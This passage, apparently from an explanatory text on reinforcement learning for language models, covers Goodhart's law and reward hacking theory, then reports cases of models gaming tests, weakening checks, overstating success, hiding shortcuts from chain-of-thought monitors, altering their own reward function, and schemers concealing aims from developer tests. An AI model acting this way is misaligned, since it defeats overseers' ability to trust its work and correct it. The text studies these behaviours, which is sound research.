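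In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second. In their shorter runs, different training methods led to different ceilings for the same model. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while changing how they normalised advantages had little effect on it. Some methods that were ahead early in training had lower ceilings.

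A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached its global optimum. The run heading for 0.52 used the same network and rewards as the run heading for 0.61, so better policies were available. The ceiling A depends on the whole training recipe. It is also a ceiling on the average success rate, so it doesn't show whether the model has lost rare solutions.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) questions how early A can be estimated, finding that the curve usually flattens only after more compute than most runs use. Before that point, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits as well as the S-shaped curve, and both explained more than 99% of the variation on average. In maths, their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but they were less reliable in coding and planning.

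*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also uses a straight line, because most of its runs never reached the flat part. On this line, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the success rate. If a model starts at 0.4 and gains 0.1 each time, it reaches 1 after a millionfold increase. The success rate can't go higher, so the line has to bend somewhere, but data from the straight part can't show where. The paper also finds that models with a lower prediction error after pretraining, their initial training on text, score higher after reinforcement learning. The starting policy matters here too, as it did for the robot that started at 0.6 or 0.7.

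### Telling the cases apart

Several checks can help explain why a curve has stopped rising. The last column of the table refers to a true ceiling, where no available policy has a higher J.

| Check | Local optimum | Plateau | True ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from different policies | Some runs end higher | Some runs rise much sooner | No run ends higher |
| Use much larger batches | The policy stays where it is | Rare successes appear and the policy starts to improve | No lasting improvement |
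| Train first on examples of a better solution, then continue with the same reward | The policy keeps its higher J | The policy keeps its higher J | Examples can't raise J |
| Change the old policy gradually into a better one | J falls before it rises | J stays level or rises | There is no better policy |

The checks can rule out a global optimum more reliably than they can confirm one. A single run with a higher J proves that the old policy was not a global optimum, but even if ten runs end at the same level, they may all have missed the same better solution. The last check is also uncertain in a large network, because J may fall along one path between two policies but not along another.

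Before running any of them, a developer should score the better solution with the reward used in training. If it scores lower than the policy's usual behaviour, the problem is in the objective, not the search. Verifier errors can also lower the maximum achievable reward. If the verifier rejects 20% of correct answers at random, a model that solves every problem has an average reward of 0.8, so a reward curve that flattens there may already have reached its maximum.

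## What happens when an imperfect reward is pushed higher

A reward curve can also keep rising after the policy has stopped improving at the intended task. Almost every reward in use is a *proxy reward*, a measure that only partly matches what the designer wants. The can robot's counter is a proxy for a tidy office, and a reward model's score is a proxy for a helpful answer. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend, as the boat did when it circled for points instead of finishing the race.

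*Goodhart's law* describes the general problem. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Exam marks, for example, reflect knowledge fairly well until students have a strong enough reason to cheat. If the law holds in reinforcement learning, training on a proxy will first improve true performance and later damage it.

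### How the two curves part

Suppose a language model answers a question in one of three ways, and its reward model overrates confident, neatly formatted text.

| Answer | Share before training | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 29% | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, but confident and neat | 1% | 1.5 | 0 |

The best policy under a KL penalty is found by multiplying the reference policy's probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is the penalty's weight, and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller β lets the policy move further towards high-reward outputs.

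| β | Average proxy reward | Correct answers | Wrong but neat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.31 | 29% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 51% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 70% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 79% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 1.13 | 70% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 1.42 | 16% | 84% |

The average proxy reward rises throughout the table, while the share of correct answers climbs to 79% and then falls below its starting level. At first, training mostly removes vague answers, which raises both measures. Once few vague answers remain, the main way to raise the proxy further is to replace correct answers with wrong ones. A correct answer gains probability only while its reward of 1 is above the average, so the share of correct answers peaks when the average proxy reward reaches 1. The proxy reward keeps rising past that point, so an engineer who watched only the reward would miss the decline in correct answers.

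### A geometric explanation

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the turn for problems with a finite number of states and actions. It describes a policy by its *occupancy*, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. J is the sum of each entry multiplied by its reward. The possible occupancies form a solid with flat faces, and each corner belongs to a policy that never acts at random.

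For example, the can robot might choose among three rooms. The meeting room has 10 cans, but 7 are full and meant for a party. The kitchen has 8 empty cans, and the storeroom has none. The proxy counts all cans, while the designer wants only the empty ones. The robot starts by choosing each room with probability 1/3, and training changes these probabilities in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

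| Point on the path | Meeting room | Kitchen | Storeroom | All cans (proxy) | Empty cans (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.00 | 3.67 |
| Storeroom visits reach zero | 56% | 44% | 0% | 9.11 | 5.22 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.00 | 3.00 |

Subtracting the average proxy reward of 6 from each room's count gives a starting direction of +4 for the meeting room, +2 for the kitchen and −6 for the storeroom. The robot visits both rooms with cans more often, so the true reward rises too. When the storeroom's probability reaches zero, the path hits a face of the solid and must turn. From there the robot can raise the proxy only by replacing kitchen trips with meeting-room trips, and each replacement gains two counted cans but loses five empty ones.

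Karwowski and colleagues measure the disagreement between two rewards as an angle. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically. In this example, the angle is 49°. If the angle is below 90° and the policy starts away from the faces, the true reward must rise until the policy's path first hits a face. In a larger problem, the path hits one face after another and turns at each. Each turn may send it in a direction that lowers the true reward, and this becomes more likely as the angle grows and as training continues.

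To estimate how often this happens, the researchers generated small grids, trees and random environments. They drew a true reward for each and blended it with a second random reward to make ten proxies at increasing distances. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure includes even tiny drops and depends on how they drew the proxies, so it can't be applied to the rewards that developers write. Still, the true reward never fell in about four experiments out of five, so Goodhart's law has many exceptions.

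The same geometry leads to a rule for when to stop. The designer chooses θ, the largest angle that the proxy could plausibly make with the true reward, and stops training when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved in occupancy}} < \sin\theta \times \lVert R \rVert$$

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector after subtracting the average. In the three-room example, ‖R‖ is √(4² + 2² + 6²) = 7.48. The gain per unit of distance is also 7.48 on the first stretch, but only 1.41 along the face, which is 0.19 times ‖R‖, or sin 11° × ‖R‖. A designer who allows for an angle above 11° therefore stops at the face, with 5.22 empty cans per trip, the best point on the path.

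This caution can lose reward. If all the cans in the meeting room had been empty, the proxy would have been perfect, but the rule would still have stopped the robot at 9.11 cans instead of 10. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also doesn't protect a designer whose θ is too small.

### When a proxy can never mislead

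We might hope to find proxies that are safe however hard training pushes them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), set out what that would require. Two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from one policy to the other can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers are the rewards for each room, in that order.

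| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | A higher proxy score never goes with a lower true score |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen but are worth less |

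Leaving out the kitchen is safe in the first row, and ignoring the rooms' different values is safe in the third, but small changes to the numbers make both simplifications unsafe.

Even the safe rows apply only to a robot that never acts at random. If it can act at random, the pair in the first row becomes hackable. One policy always cleans only the attic, for a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, which lowers the proxy score to 0.9 but raises the true score to 1.9.

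Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same J. Both objectives are sums over occupancies, so each rises in a fixed direction. Unless the two directions are the same, some small step raises one objective and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness. If the set of policies is finite, however, useful unhackable proxies exist.

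The researchers concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It treats both kinds of disagreement alike, although a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward seldom matters, because training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. A hackable pair of rewards also may not lead to hacking in practice. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, so a developer has to consider which policies a particular training run is likely to reach.

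### Over-optimising a reward model

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect for language models. Asking people to grade every stage of training would have been too expensive, so a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, took the place of the human judges. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then trained policies against the proxies and used the gold model to check the results. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed the formula

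$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})}$$

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is about 2.7 times that value. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, it peaks at 1.48 when d is 7.4. Larger proxy reward models had a lower b. Cutting b to 0.15 in this example moves the peak to d = 20 and doubles its height to 3. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary of the results, more training data for the reward model also made the decline milder.

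The formula helps explain why a better reward model is worth the extra resources, but it describes agreement with another model, whose mistakes may differ from a person's. It also provides little evidence about verifiers, which developers often expect to be harder to hack. Wang and colleagues argue that every type of reward compresses many qualities into one number, so very different responses, such as a valid argument and an invented one that reach the same answer, can get the same score. They expect stronger training to favour whichever response is easier to produce. This account is useful for organising known cases, but it doesn't predict how soon a particular reward will fail.

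### Two cases from 2026

We can trace what a reward reinforces by comparing responses that have some trait with those that don't. Let p be the share of responses with the trait. If each update multiplies a response's probability by e^(ηA) and rescales, then

$$\frac{dp}{d\eta} = p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar{R}_{\text{with}} - \bar{R}_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the last two terms are the average rewards with and without the trait. A trait spreads if responses that have it score higher on average, whether or not the trait is the reason. Suppose a word appears in one response in 1,000 and raises the score of otherwise similar responses by 0.1. After 50 updates at η = 1, it appears in about 13% of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common.

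#### A reward for playfulness

OpenAI ran into an unusually harmless case of this problem. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase seemed minor until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed many more creatures in the model's metaphors.

ChatGPT offered a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. It produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other ChatGPT responses. The instructions alone might have explained this, so OpenAI also examined the rewards used in training by comparing responses to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score responses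 with those words higher.

The designers wanted playfulness, but the reward also reinforced mentions of goblins, which were one sign of it. In a method such as GRPO, a very small difference in reward is enough to do this. If four responses mention goblins and score 0.72 while four others score 0.70, dividing by the standard deviation turns the difference into advantages of +1 and −1. OpenAI's comparison doesn't prove that the reward favoured the words themselves, since responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, but the update reinforces the words in either case.

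Training applied the reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of creatures also rose without them, by nearly the same proportion. The habit spread partly through the network's parameters, which all prompts share, and partly through the training data. OpenAI reused some of the model's responses as examples for supervised training, which made creature words more frequent in later responses. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further checks found an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

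Removing a faulty reward does not undo what a model has already learned from it, or what the next model has learned from that model's responses. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it used those words even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the words.

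#### A penalty on the wrong text

While trying to prevent reward hacking in a training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). This reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, is the text a model writes before its answer. Developers read it to find out how the model reached a result.

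*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the measurements from Google's accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). They come from a small run that was not part of any released model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

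The penalty discourages the combination of taking a shortcut and mentioning it, so a model can avoid the penalty by dropping either part. For example, if an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, a shortcut earns 1, and mentioning the shortcut brings a penalty of 1, then a mentioned shortcut earns 0, less than an honest attempt, but an unmentioned one still earns 1. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have missed the unmentioned shortcuts and concluded that the penalty was working.

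If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. This calculation is rough because features associated with hacking are not a direct count of hacks. A comparable run gives better evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less. In that run, the reasoning was hidden from the grader, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Both results come from single small runs, but they are consistent with a 2025 finding by OpenAI researchers that penalising a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to hack.

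### How common reward hacking is

Published rates vary enormously. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of dangers from advanced AI, Rogero (2026) collected several from that year:

- METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack about 80% of its runs on an early version of one programming test.
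- The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at fixing software problems. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution.
- Transluce, a research organisation, studied real coding sessions with users. It found that models often overstated their success or weakened checks on their work, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

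These percentages can't be averaged into an overall rate, because they have different denominators (attempts, successes and sessions) and two of the three come from tests where a shortcut was available. But they do show that hacking is a routine problem in demanding coding tasks, and that ordinary users encounter it too.

Asking a model not to cheat may do little. In METR's 2025 tests, a model hacked in 80% of its attempts, both under the original prompt and when the prompt also asked it not to cheat. The rate rose to 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

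The evidence on whether more capable models hack more is mixed. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, whose tasks a model can pass only by cheating, found the same, except for Claude models. SpecBench, which uses long programming tasks, found less hacking overall in more capable models. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested on them. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

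Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. A model has most to gain from a shortcut when it can't solve the task honestly, but it needs enough skill to find one. Suppose a weak model can't solve 60% of tasks honestly and finds a shortcut for 20% of those, so it hacks 12% of the time. A stronger model that fails 20% and finds a shortcut for 60% of those also hacks 12% of the time. If the stronger model fails 90% of harder tasks and still finds a shortcut for 60% of those, its rate rises to 54%. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that didn't hack standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions.

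Training itself can make hacking more frequent. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports results for models trained in a programming environment of the same name, built to study this, and then tested on HumanEval, a separate programming test. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hacked 3% of the time before any of this training and 38% after it. Another hacked 3% of the time after supervised training on examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. The models are small and the environment was designed to be hackable, but the hacking carried over to tasks outside it.

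The Qwen Team saw the same pressure while training a much larger coding model on real software problems whose solutions are already public. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) plots the model's score on a standard coding test against training steps for two runs. The team had removed the obvious copies of each solution in both runs. One run also had a blocker, which stopped suspicious commands and told the model they were prohibited.

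Without the blocker, the model increasingly found other ways to retrieve solutions as it became more capable. A rising score in that run therefore reflects both better programming and better searching, because both earn the same reward. With the blocker, the model's average number of steps per task grew from 50 to 130, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long problems. The team inspected samples by hand and concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated hacking. But a few months later, *The Verification Horizon*, from the same company, still listed retrieving or looking up an existing solution among the shortcuts that coding agents may take.

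### Remedies and their limits

*Early stopping* needs no change to the reward. Developers check true performance at intervals, by expert review or a separate test, and keep the version that did best. This works well if the decline is gradual. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so infrequent checks may come too late. Stopping also gives up any real improvement from further training. The independent check becomes a proxy too if developers use it to choose among many versions.

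A *KL penalty* limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. In the example with three kinds of answer, a β of 0.3 would have stopped training near the best point, but choosing that β required knowing the true values. The penalty depends on how unusual a behaviour was for the reference model, not on whether it is good. If the reference model shows a behaviour 1% of the time, making it certain adds ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units of KL, which subtracts 0.46 from the reward at β = 0.1, whether the behaviour is a brilliant solution or a hack. Gao and his co-authors found that a KL penalty gave no better gold score than early stopping at the same distance from the starting policy, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

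Using *several reward models* can help when their mistakes differ. Suppose a second reward model gives the neat but wrong answer 0.2 instead of 1.5, and both models give the correct answer 1. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the correct answer now gets the higher reward. But two models trained on the same comparisons may have learned the same preference for neat formatting, in which case the neat answer still gets 1.5. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of reward models reduced hacking but did not end it, because the models shared some of their errors. Karwowski and colleagues developed a related method that maximises the worst true reward within a chosen angle of the proxy. Like their stopping rule, it needs a sound estimate of that angle.

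*Better verifiers* address the fault directly. *Multi-step SWE* treats all code from the agent as potentially hostile. Its verifier rebuilds the program from source, runs it without access to the expected outputs or the recorded reward, and gives zero if the tests don't run in full. Its developers also attacked the verifier during development, using submissions designed to earn a reward without doing the work. Repairs of this kind can be very effective against a known fault. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes hacking during training in faulty software environments, and reports repeatedly finding none in its own model after the environments were repaired.

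However, developers can close only the gaps they know about. Rogero notes that more capable models find more ways around a block, and considers it usually infeasible to prevent every form of cheating. This matters less for a short calculation, which leaves little room for shortcuts, than for an agent with internet access and a large software project.

Developers can also monitor and penalise hacking during training. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives this creates when the monitor is imperfect. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, a rule-breaking attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and an honest one succeeds 50% of the time. If the monitor detects a violation with probability q and subtracts 2 from the reward, breaking the rule earns an average reward of 0.9 − 2q. This exceeds the honest attempt's average of 0.5 whenever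 q is below 20%.

A higher penalty or a better monitor changes this threshold, but a violation that escapes detection still earns the full reward. If some violations are harder to detect than others, training shifts towards them. Baum concludes that more training can then make a model less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. This argument is about what the reward favours, not how often training finds it. The Qwen Team's monitor reduced the hacks it could recognise to almost nothing while honest passes rose, so a penalty can help a lot even if nobody knows how many hacks the monitor misses.

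## Whether the trained agent itself pursues reward

The boat that circled a lagoon for points earned a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend, but its score alone can't tell us what its network had learned to aim at. The network may have learned to turn whenever certain targets came into view, with no representation of the score. People who say that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers may mean any of three things:

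- *Training selects for reward.* Updates make an action more likely when it earns more than the policy's average.
- *The agent earns high reward.* Its average return is high in the situations it trained on.
- *The agent aims at reward.* Its choices depend on what it expects to be rewarded, and would change if that expectation changed.

The policy gradient formula supports the claim that training selects for rewarded behaviour, and a rising reward curve supports the claim that the agent gets high reward. To test whether an agent aims at reward, researchers have to separate reward from the things that usually come with it and see whether the agent pursues reward or one of those other things.

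### A runner that ignored the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, and everything else gives 0. The researchers trained networks with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin beside a wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random reachable places and ran the trained policy without further training.

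The policy still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Although training had selected for reward and the policy had earned high reward in its training levels, it did not aim at the coin, let alone at the reward of 10.

Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent's abilities carry over to a new setting, but its behaviour there serves a different objective from the one it was trained on. The reward function matched the designers' intent, since it rewarded getting the coin. The failure also differs from reward hacking, where the agent gets a high reward for a bad result, because the reward in CoinRun's test levels was low.

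When the coin is always at the right-hand end, "go right" and "go to the coin" earn the same reward, so they have the same J. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Suppose a runner that ignores the coin misses it in half of those levels and succeeds everywhere else. Its average reward is 10 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.5) = 9.9, compared with 10 for a runner that goes to the coin. Updates can now favour going to the coin because of this small difference.

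Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that the extra variety didn't have to cover every position. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also found coins in the rest of it. Variety was less effective in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese within a region at the upper right corner and varied the region's size. Their agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner itself.

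PPO's critic, the network trained to predict returns, had learned yet another association. In CoinRun, its predictions were highest when the character stood against the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, a policy that followed the critic would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The actual policy ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so the critic's predictions were not determining where the policy went.

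In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening them. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. Designers can cause this kind of mistake by rewarding a sub-goal, but this agent learned it from a reward given only for opening chests. Keys were easier to get than open chests, and collecting them nearly always helped during training.

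These were small networks that learned from scratch and saw only the screen, so they had little opportunity to learn what a reward is. The experiments show that an agent can earn high reward without aiming for it, but they can't show how often this happens in systems that know about their own training.

### The case against reward as a target

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that reward is not the trained agent's optimisation target. He limited the claim to policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which learn a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. He also defined a *reward optimiser* strictly, as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

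Turner began by noting that reward in these algorithms acts as a weight on the update, so it strengthens whatever computations in the network led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before the reward, the network was processing the rubbish, the bin and the movement of the robot's arm, so the update strengthens the connections between these. The update has no special tendency to create a computation about the button, and it can't strengthen one that never influenced an action.

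Later the robot may learn that the button causes the updates. By then, according to Turner, it judges plans by what it has already learned to pursue, such as putting rubbish in bins. If the robot pressed the button itself, the updates would train it to press the button more and collect less rubbish. A robot that aims to collect rubbish and can foresee this has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner compared it to a person who avoids a drug they know would be intensely pleasurable because they fear becoming an addict.

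He then answered two arguments for the opposite view. One is that training selects agents for high reward, so it must produce agents that aim at reward. But evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and most people care more about food, friends or love than about having as many descendants as possible. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the agent earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours "reach the red object" as strongly as "get reward".

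The other argument relies on theorems showing that certain algorithms reach the policy with the highest return. Turner replied that if such theorems described real learners, we would all become drug addicts. If a drug on the far side of the world gave an enormous reward, a learner that met the theorems' conditions would eventually travel there to take it. Real learners don't meet those conditions because they don't try every action in every situation, and a robot that did would soon destroy itself. The theorems also describe only which actions a policy ends up taking, and an agent can take the best-rewarded actions for many reasons.

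The comparison with evolution shows that a system selected for reward doesn't necessarily aim at reward, though any particular system still might. Turner accepted this, and expected capable agents to care about reward to some extent, as many people care about pleasure, without making it their main aim.

### Objections, and Turner's later position

Critics replied that a method which doesn't itself plan for reward can train a network that does. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates occasionally swap. If the left button starts with the higher rate, a network with no inputs learns to press it. After a swap, the network keeps pressing left until many more updates have changed its parameters.

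A network with memory can be trained in the same way, with its past choices and rewards as input. The best such policy infers from this record whether the buttons have swapped. If it initially gives a swap a probability of 1%, each consecutive failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds are 64 to 99 after three failures and 256 to 99 after four, so it changes buttons after the fourth. It does this without any change to its parameters. In a reasonable sense this network pursues reward, although REINFORCE only strengthened behaviour that had earned reward.

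This is an exception to any general rule that policy gradients can't produce reward-pursuing agents, but it depends on the design. The network received its rewards as inputs, and the swaps made tracking them useful. Critics also pointed to systems that search when choosing an action. AlphaZero, for example, compares possible moves by their predicted results. A chatbot system that writes 16 answers and sends the one its reward model scores highest is, as a whole, optimising that score. Turner had excluded most such systems from his claim, so these cases limit its scope more than they refute it.

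Developers also select for reward when they compare algorithms, adjust settings and keep the versions that score well. This favours high-scoring models even where a single gradient update would not. Like the updates, however, this selection acts on behaviour, so an agent that aims at reward has an advantage only if it scores higher than the others.

The objection that most changed Turner's mind concerns language models. His robot learned about the button only after acquiring other aims, whereas a language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before its first reinforcement learning update. It may already write "the grader probably checks the output format" in its reasoning, and when that thought leads to a rewarded answer, the update makes such thoughts more likely. In 2025 Turner withdrew his argument that thoughts about reward would come too late to be strengthened,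 and he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. His other two reasons are that a model trained on many stories about AI systems obsessed with reward may come to act like them, and that deliberately training a model to put reward first would probably be easy.

He kept his main conclusions that reinforcement learning does not by definition produce reward optimisers and that ordinary training is still unlikely to produce one spontaneously. He also argued that the spread of reward hacking does not refute him. A model that writes the expected test outputs into its code has found an unintended way to satisfy the task's specification. A reward optimiser in his sense would target the reward signal itself, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. In an Anthropic experiment that trained a model on increasingly serious forms of cheating, the model altered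 its own reward function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

Turner proposed a test that could prove him wrong. It requires a system produced by standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that told it to maximise reward. The system would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal itself. These conditions make his claim testable but narrow, because a model could do whatever it believed its grader wanted, against its developers' wishes, and still not count as a reward optimiser.

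### Several motives, one reward

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris offer a way to compare the competing predictions. They treat a model's decisions as the combined effect of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions the model believes will lead to some result. The term describes the model's behaviour and does not imply that the network contains a separate part for each motivation.

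In a simplified version of their main example, a coding agent receives a reward of 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose 5% of the tasks have a faulty test that a correct program would fail, and the agent is skilled enough to achieve whatever it aims at.

| Motive | Average reward | Likely behaviour if grading stops |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the user intended | 0.95 | Carries on as before |
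| Make the tests pass | 1 | Still tries to pass any tests it finds |
| Earn reward | 1 | Uncertain; may act as if someone might still be grading |
| Gain power later, by earning reward now in order to be deployed | 1 | May turn to its later aim |

Three of the motives earn full reward, so reward alone can't determine which one the agent learns, much as it couldn't determine whether the agent learned "go right" or "go to the coin". The motives would produce different behaviour only in situations outside training, where the difference could be very large. Mallen and Shlegeris call an agent a *schemer* if it earns reward as a means to a long-term goal of its own.

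The faulty tests put the intended motive at a disadvantage. Suppose it produces 99% of responses at first and the motive to earn reward produces the other 1%. If each update multiplies a response's probability by e^(ηA) and rescales, then at η = 1 the odds of reward-seeking grow by a factor of e^0.05 per update. Reward-seeking then produces half of the responses after about 92 updates. If the responses were instead split between a motive to make the tests pass and a motive to earn reward, their shares would stay the same.

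A combination of narrow habits can also earn full reward. An agent might aim to pass tests in programming tasks and to get high scores from the reward model in conversations, without a single aim behind both. Mallen and Shlegeris expect agents with such combinations to do worse in unfamiliar tasks than agents with a general motive, who can work out what will score well. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few habits may be enough.

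When several motives earn the same reward, other factors determine which one the agent learns. Pretraining makes some patterns common before reinforcement learning begins. A single general motive might need fewer parameters than a long list of habits, but acting on a habit is quicker than reasoning about the grader every time. Far more long-term goals would lead to scheming than there are versions of wanting reward, so a schemer is the more likely result if all these goals are about equally likely to arise. These factors favour different motives, and nobody has measured how much each one matters.

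The order in which a model tries strategies also matters. If a monitor catches a model's hack early in training, the model may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also illustrates how the outcome depends on the starting point. The strategies a model happens to explore first get most of the reinforcement, so two models can end up with different solutions under the same reward.

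Developers also test models before release, which affects which models they deploy. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an *honest test*, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks only reward accepts, and the developers can retrain it, while a model that seeks to be deployed refuses because accepting would expose its aims. Such tests can therefore remove simple reward-seekers and leave models that hide their aims, unless developers can recognise these another way.

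Mallen and Shlegeris point out that their definition of a motivation fits any behaviour, since an agent can always be described as seeking to perform exactly the actions it performs. They consider this helpful because the same model can then cover both goals and fixed habits. But because the definition doesn't rule out any behaviour, the model makes useful predictions only when combined with assumptions about which motives are likely in the first place. The model does explain why high reward is poor evidence about motives.

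### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns part of this reasoning into equations. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that don't. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, the expected reward is

$$R = p\,s_{\text{seek}} + (1-p)\,s_{\text{task}}$$

where s_seek is the average reward of the reward-seeking attempts and s_task that of the others, which rely on skills specific to the task. Both skills can improve, each in proportion to how often the model uses it, and both can reach the maximum. A model can therefore finish training with a perfect score either way.

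Suppose the model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts and succeeds in 80% of those, compared with 40% of the rest. Its expected reward is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.404. Let each of the three quantities be the output of a softmax with a single adjustable score, like the can robot's probability of turning left. The slopes of R in two of these scores are

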